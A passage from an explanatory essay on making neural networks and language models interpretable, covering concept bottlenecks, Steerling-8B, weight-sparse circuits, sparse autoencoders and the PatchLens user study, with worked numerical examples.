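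The pilot also gave the city reasons to stop, such as the rise in investigations, that it couldn't have found by inspecting the model. Even good results wouldn't have settled whether a city should score people who apply for welfare, or how many needless home visits are acceptable for each problem found.

An individual explanation would have revealed even less. A woman the pilot wrongly flagged could have received an accurate list of the data behind her score and used it to correct an error in her file. But she wouldn't have learned from it that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

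## Can neural networks and language models be written in a readable form?

A resident of Amsterdam could object to one of the welfare model's 15 inputs because each input meant something by itself. Networks that process scans or text take in pixels and pieces of words, so most of the earlier forms don't work for them. A decision tree could split on whether pixel 300 is dark, but nobody could tell whether that was a sensible test. The language model that Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied in *PatchLens* splits "Colosseum" into four pieces, the last of which is "um", and a curve showing the effect of "um" would be useless.

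The parameters don't make a network readable either. Even the small network for recognising handwritten digits in *Readable Twins of Unreadable Models* (Pancerz, Kulicki and colleagues, 2025) has about 81,000 parameters. The weight of 3.0 in the lender's equation applies to debt, but most weights in a network connect one intermediate number to another. In a common type of network, a developer can double all the weights leading into a unit and halve all those leading out of it without changing any prediction, so the size of a single weight means little.

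A unit can also be involved in several unrelated concepts. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1). If the first number is 0, A and C may both be absent or both be present. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition. It works well enough because most concepts are absent from any given text, but nobody can tell which concepts are present by reading one number at a time.

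Developers have tried to get around these problems by building named concepts into the network, removing most of its connections, or training it normally and describing it afterwards.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first converts its input into scores for concepts that people chose in advance, and then predicts from those scores alone:

input → named concepts → output

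Developers train it on examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, and penalise mistakes in either.

Suppose applicants send the lender a letter about their finances. The network reads one letter and gives it 0.9 for "irregular income", 0.8 for "recent job change" and 0.1 for "medical debt". A weighted sum then produces the score:

s = −2.0 + 1.5 · 0.9 + 1.0 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.2

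This corresponds to a 55% chance of default. A loan officer who knows that the job change was a promotion within the same company can set that concept to 0, which lowers the score to −0.6 and the risk to 35%.

The sum is exact and covers every step after the concept scores, but it doesn't show how the network got 0.9 from the letter. That score may also encode something other than irregular income. If applicants from one district get 0.9 and applicants from another get 0.7 for equally irregular incomes, the difference between districts appears in the sum as a difference in income. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, known as concept leakage, and gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Checking the arithmetic can't reveal the leak, because the sum would still correctly predict what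 happens when someone changes the concept's score.

### A new sum for every image

Lobet and Chiaromonte distrust learned concepts because naming them is subjective. Their networks, called PiNets, keep inputs that people already understand and compute new weights for them in each case:

ŷ = a + Σ πⱼ(x) · zⱼ

Suppose an image has three pixels, with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. From the whole image, the network computes the weights 2, 1 and 0 and a constant term a = −1. The score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 − 1 = 1.6. The third pixel added nothing to the sum, but it may have affected the other two weights, and this influence wouldn't be visible in the sum. For example, a network could give weight only to the pixels showing a cat, even if it recognised the cat partly from a nearby litter box.

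Lobet and Chiaromonte check for this by multiplying the image by its weights, which removes whatever the network marked as irrelevant, and running the network again on the result. If the prediction or the weights change, the explanation left out something that mattered.

Another test measured whether the weights marked the right parts of artificial images containing simple shapes. The detection score multiplies the share of the relevant area that the weights mark by the share of the irrelevant area that they leave out. Marking 80% of a shape and leaving out 90% of the background gives 0.72, while marking the entire image gives 0.

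The result depended on the decoder, the part of the network that produces the weights. The version mentioned earlier, which classified accurately but hardly beat chance at marking the shapes, had a very simple decoder. Decoders designed for spatial patterns did much better. Before any fine-tuning, these PiNets also beat Grad-CAM, a method that draws heat maps for ordinary image networks. With fine-tuning, they matched it only when Lobet and Chiaromonte added techniques such as combining several networks. Training on the correct locations worked best, but someone has to mark those locations by hand. The scores compare the weights with the known locations of the shapes, so they don't show what a person would conclude from the weights.

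### A language model built from concepts

A language model needs far more concepts than a team could list by hand, so Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used other language models to compile a library of 33,732 concepts. One model tagged 44 million short passages. The team grouped the resulting 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A second model then assigned concepts to about 11 billion passages of training text.

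These labels are rough. When a language model judged how relevant the assigned concepts were to new passages, the average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. A label also applies to a whole passage and doesn't identify the words that express the concept. During training, the model estimates a concept's strength at each word and combines the estimates as

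1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With word estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.3 ≈ 0.78, so one word with a high estimate is enough to satisfy the label.

Madsen and colleagues used the labelled text to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary language model ends with a long list of numbers, h, which it converts into a score for every word it could write. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

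h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model multiplies each concept's fixed direction by how active the concept is. The conversion into word scores is linear, so every word's score splits into the same three parts.

Suppose the word "dose" has a score of 4.0, with 2.0 from named concepts such as pharmacology, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. These numbers would add up exactly even if the concepts were useless, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make such an explanation exact but uninformative. They therefore train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and randomly drop the remainder during training so that the model learns not to depend on it.

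Coverage is the combined size of the two concept parts, named and unnamed, divided by the total size of all three parts. In the example, this is 3.5 / 4.0, or 87.5%. Coverage would be the same if the named concepts contributed only 0.2 and the unnamed ones 3.3. The model has many more unnamed concepts than named ones, and a reader can't check a concept that has no name. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that people can read most of a prediction.

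The concept layer also contains only 4% of Steerling's parameters. The other 96% determine how active each concept is, and they are as hard to read as the parameters of any other network. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Tracing a passage to its sources

Steerling can trace a passage it has generated to concepts, to words in the prompt and to training texts, but only the tracing to concepts is exact.

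The concept contributions come directly from the sum, and a user can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept. But a concept may have effects that are hard to guess from its name. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. They now subtract only the part of a concept that makes words more likely.

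For the words in the prompt, they use a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a hidden word, moves in small steps towards the actual word, and averages the slope of the output along the way:

contribution = (value − starting value) · average slope

Suppose a score equals z², where z is an input. When z goes from 0 to 3, the score rises by 9. Multiplying the distance of 3 by the slope at the end, which is 6, gives 18. Multiplying it by the average of the slopes at the ends of ten equal steps gives 9.9, and using 100 steps gives 9.09.

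Steerling learned to write by filling in hidden words, so unlike most language models, it was trained on the kind of hidden word used as the starting point. Madsen and colleagues add that the model was trained on every state along the path. This seems too strong, because during training a word is either hidden or visible, never 40% hidden.

The third account consists of training passages that resemble the output. A separate model had already turned each of the 11 billion passages into a list of numbers, and Steerling's output must be converted to the same format before the search. When Madsen and colleagues tested the search by looking up 1,000 passages from the index, the right passage was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. But they caution that a similar passage may not have caused the output, so someone investigating why Steerling made a false claim could retrieve a text that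 had no influence on it.

### What the concepts cost, and who recognised them

Many developers expect a readable network to perform worse. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report that the layer reduced performance by the same small amount at every scale. In the larger models, the concepts also matched their names better.

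Steerling's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much readability reduces performance, because the models also differ in how much training they had. Madsen and colleagues project from an 8-billion-parameter model that the concept layer would take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models.

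They also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a certain label, and tried to name the concept behind each list. Across 100 concepts, the annotators found a clear concept in 55% of responses and incoherence in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from.

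| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The language model's names were therefore at least as good as those written by people. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling, so the study tested the library. Nobody had to explain or predict what Steerling would write. A reader of one of Steerling's explanations would also see only the strongest of more than 33,000 named contributions, and many small contributions can add up to a large one, as with the house prices in Gamut.

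### Removing most of the connections

Another approach makes the network itself simple enough to trace. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights was nonzero. Each unit therefore had only a few connections.

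To find the part of a model that handles a particular task, researchers replaced as many units as they could with their average values while the model still did the task well. The remaining units formed a circuit small enough to draw.

One circuit closes quotation marks. In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

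1. One unit detects that there is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the text, the model looks back for the earlier quotation mark.
3. It copies the type of that mark and writes a matching one.

Someone who understands such a circuit can predict where it will fail. Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and could use this to make the model write the wrong number of brackets.

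The connections in the circuit diagram are the model's real weights, but everything else in the model is replaced with averages. The circuit is therefore an approximation that explains the model only on the task studied, and only as well as the reduced model performs. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could only partly explain how the model handles more complex tasks, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

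Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling is far larger, but its readable part begins only after most of the computation is done. The OpenAI circuits show the computation from start to finish, though only for a few simple tasks, and their readers were the specialists who had built the models.

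### Naming features in a finished network

Most networks already exist, and few owners would retrain theirs to make them readable. Researchers often examine such networks with a sparse autoencoder, which tries to undo superposition. They record a network's intermediate numbers for many texts and train a second network to rebuild each record from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

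h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the a's must be zero. With the three concepts from the earlier example, the autoencoder would describe (1, 1) as A and B, and (−1, −1) as C. It would describe (0, 0) as no concepts, which is usually right but is wrong when all three are present.

A person or a language model then names each direction, or "feature", after reading the texts in which it is most active. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. These descriptions are approximate because the numbers rebuilt from the features differ slightly from the originals, and a name may fit only the strongest examples.

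Madsen and colleagues object that nothing ties the features to how the network makes its predictions. They cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features, and random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on some common tests. Guide Labs has an alternative to promote, but comparison with a random baseline is a fair test. If a random baseline scores as well as a trained autoencoder, the score isn't evidence that a feature's name describes something the network uses.

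### A flow graph of a digit classifier

Pancerz and colleagues describe a whole network as a diagram, which they call its readable twin. They ran 48,000 images of handwritten digits through their small network and recorded the output of each trained layer. They then grouped similar outputs within each layer into clusters and made each cluster a node in the diagram. An arrow connects two nodes in neighbouring layers if some images passed through both.

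Suppose 200 of 1,000 images fall into cluster A in one layer, and 150 of these go on to cluster B in the next, which receives 300 images in total. The arrow has three numbers:

- certainty, the share of A's images that go to B: 150/200 = 0.75
- covering, the share of B's images that come from A: 150/300 = 0.5
- strength, the share of all images that take this step: 150/1,000 = 0.15

Pancerz and colleagues define the confidence of an arrow as the harmonic mean of its certainty and covering, here 2 · 0.75 · 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. A search algorithm then looks for high-confidence paths through the graph. The reader sees each path with charts of the digits that passed through its clusters.

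The counts are exact for the images in the training data, and the graph includes every trained layer. But the search scores a path by its individual arrows, so it may find a path that no image took. Suppose the data contain 150 sevens, all of which reach B from somewhere other than A. The arrow from B to "7" has a certainty of 0.5, a covering of 1 and a confidence of 0.67. The path from A through B to "7" then looks convincing, although none of the images in A is a seven.

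Each node also stands for a group of similar outputs, and a reader has to guess from the charts what an image's membership in that group means. Pancerz and colleagues plan to add descriptions in ordinary language. So far the twin is a way to draw a network, and they haven't measured how faithfully it reproduces the network's predictions or tested whether readers can understand it.

### Highlighted words and written reasoning

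People who use language models are more likely to see simpler explanations, such as highlighted words or the model's own account of its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. Highlights might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as the most important words, but they can't show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs of words instead. A text of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, and a reader can look at only a few.

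Written reasoning is the easiest form to read but the least closely tied to the model's computation. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations did not contain the actual reasons for their answers.

### Non-experts inside a large language model

Lincroft and colleagues gave people without AI training a browser tool for examining Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. The tool, PatchLens, offers two techniques that researchers use.

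The first is the logit lens. A language model works in layers and normally converts only the last layer's numbers into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to every layer and displays the results in a grid, with a row for each piece of the prompt and a column for each layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, layer 20 in the row for "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. These words are approximations, since later layers may overwrite them and the model may also use information that doesn't resemble any word.

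The second technique, activation patching, tests what information the model uses. Someone enters two unfinished sentences, one that should end with the city of the Eiffel Tower and one that should end with the city of the Colosseum, then drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the last piece of "Colosseum". The model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", so the moved numbers were enough to change the answer in this case. This doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same cell would matter in other sentences.

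Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson about the components of the much smaller language model GPT-2. They randomly assigned 61 people to one of the two tools.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Participants who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
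| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The difference in correct answers is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with an advantage of 2.8 answers for Transformer Explainer or of 0.3 for PatchLens. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores also can't show how much either group learned.

The difference in prompts is much clearer, and Lincroft and colleagues see it as a sign that people explored the model for themselves. Many participants adapted a question from the tutorial. After seeing "Earlier I told you my favorite color", one wrote a version about a favourite pet. But the tools encouraged different behaviour. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests writing one, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already displayed.

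PatchLens users also tended to overestimate their understanding, rating it higher than their test results on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. Lincroft and colleagues didn't test these differences statistically, but the pattern resembles the misplaced confidence of people who saw misleading highlights in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

The 13 questions were about language models in general, such as whether a model writes its answer one piece at a time. None required participants to predict what the 70-billion-parameter model would write or to find the cause of a mistake. Those tasks would be closer to the tests used for trees and scorecards. The study therefore shows that non-experts can operate these techniques, but not that they can read the model.

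Some participants also found them difficult to operate. One spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had worked. If a patch leaves the answer unchanged, the relevant information may be in another cell, the two sentences may be badly chosen, or the tool may have failed. A researcher would repeat the experiment across many layers and sentences to find out, but PatchLens changes only one cell at a time. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy students used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to a smaller model. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they couldn't tell whether it was true of the model in general.
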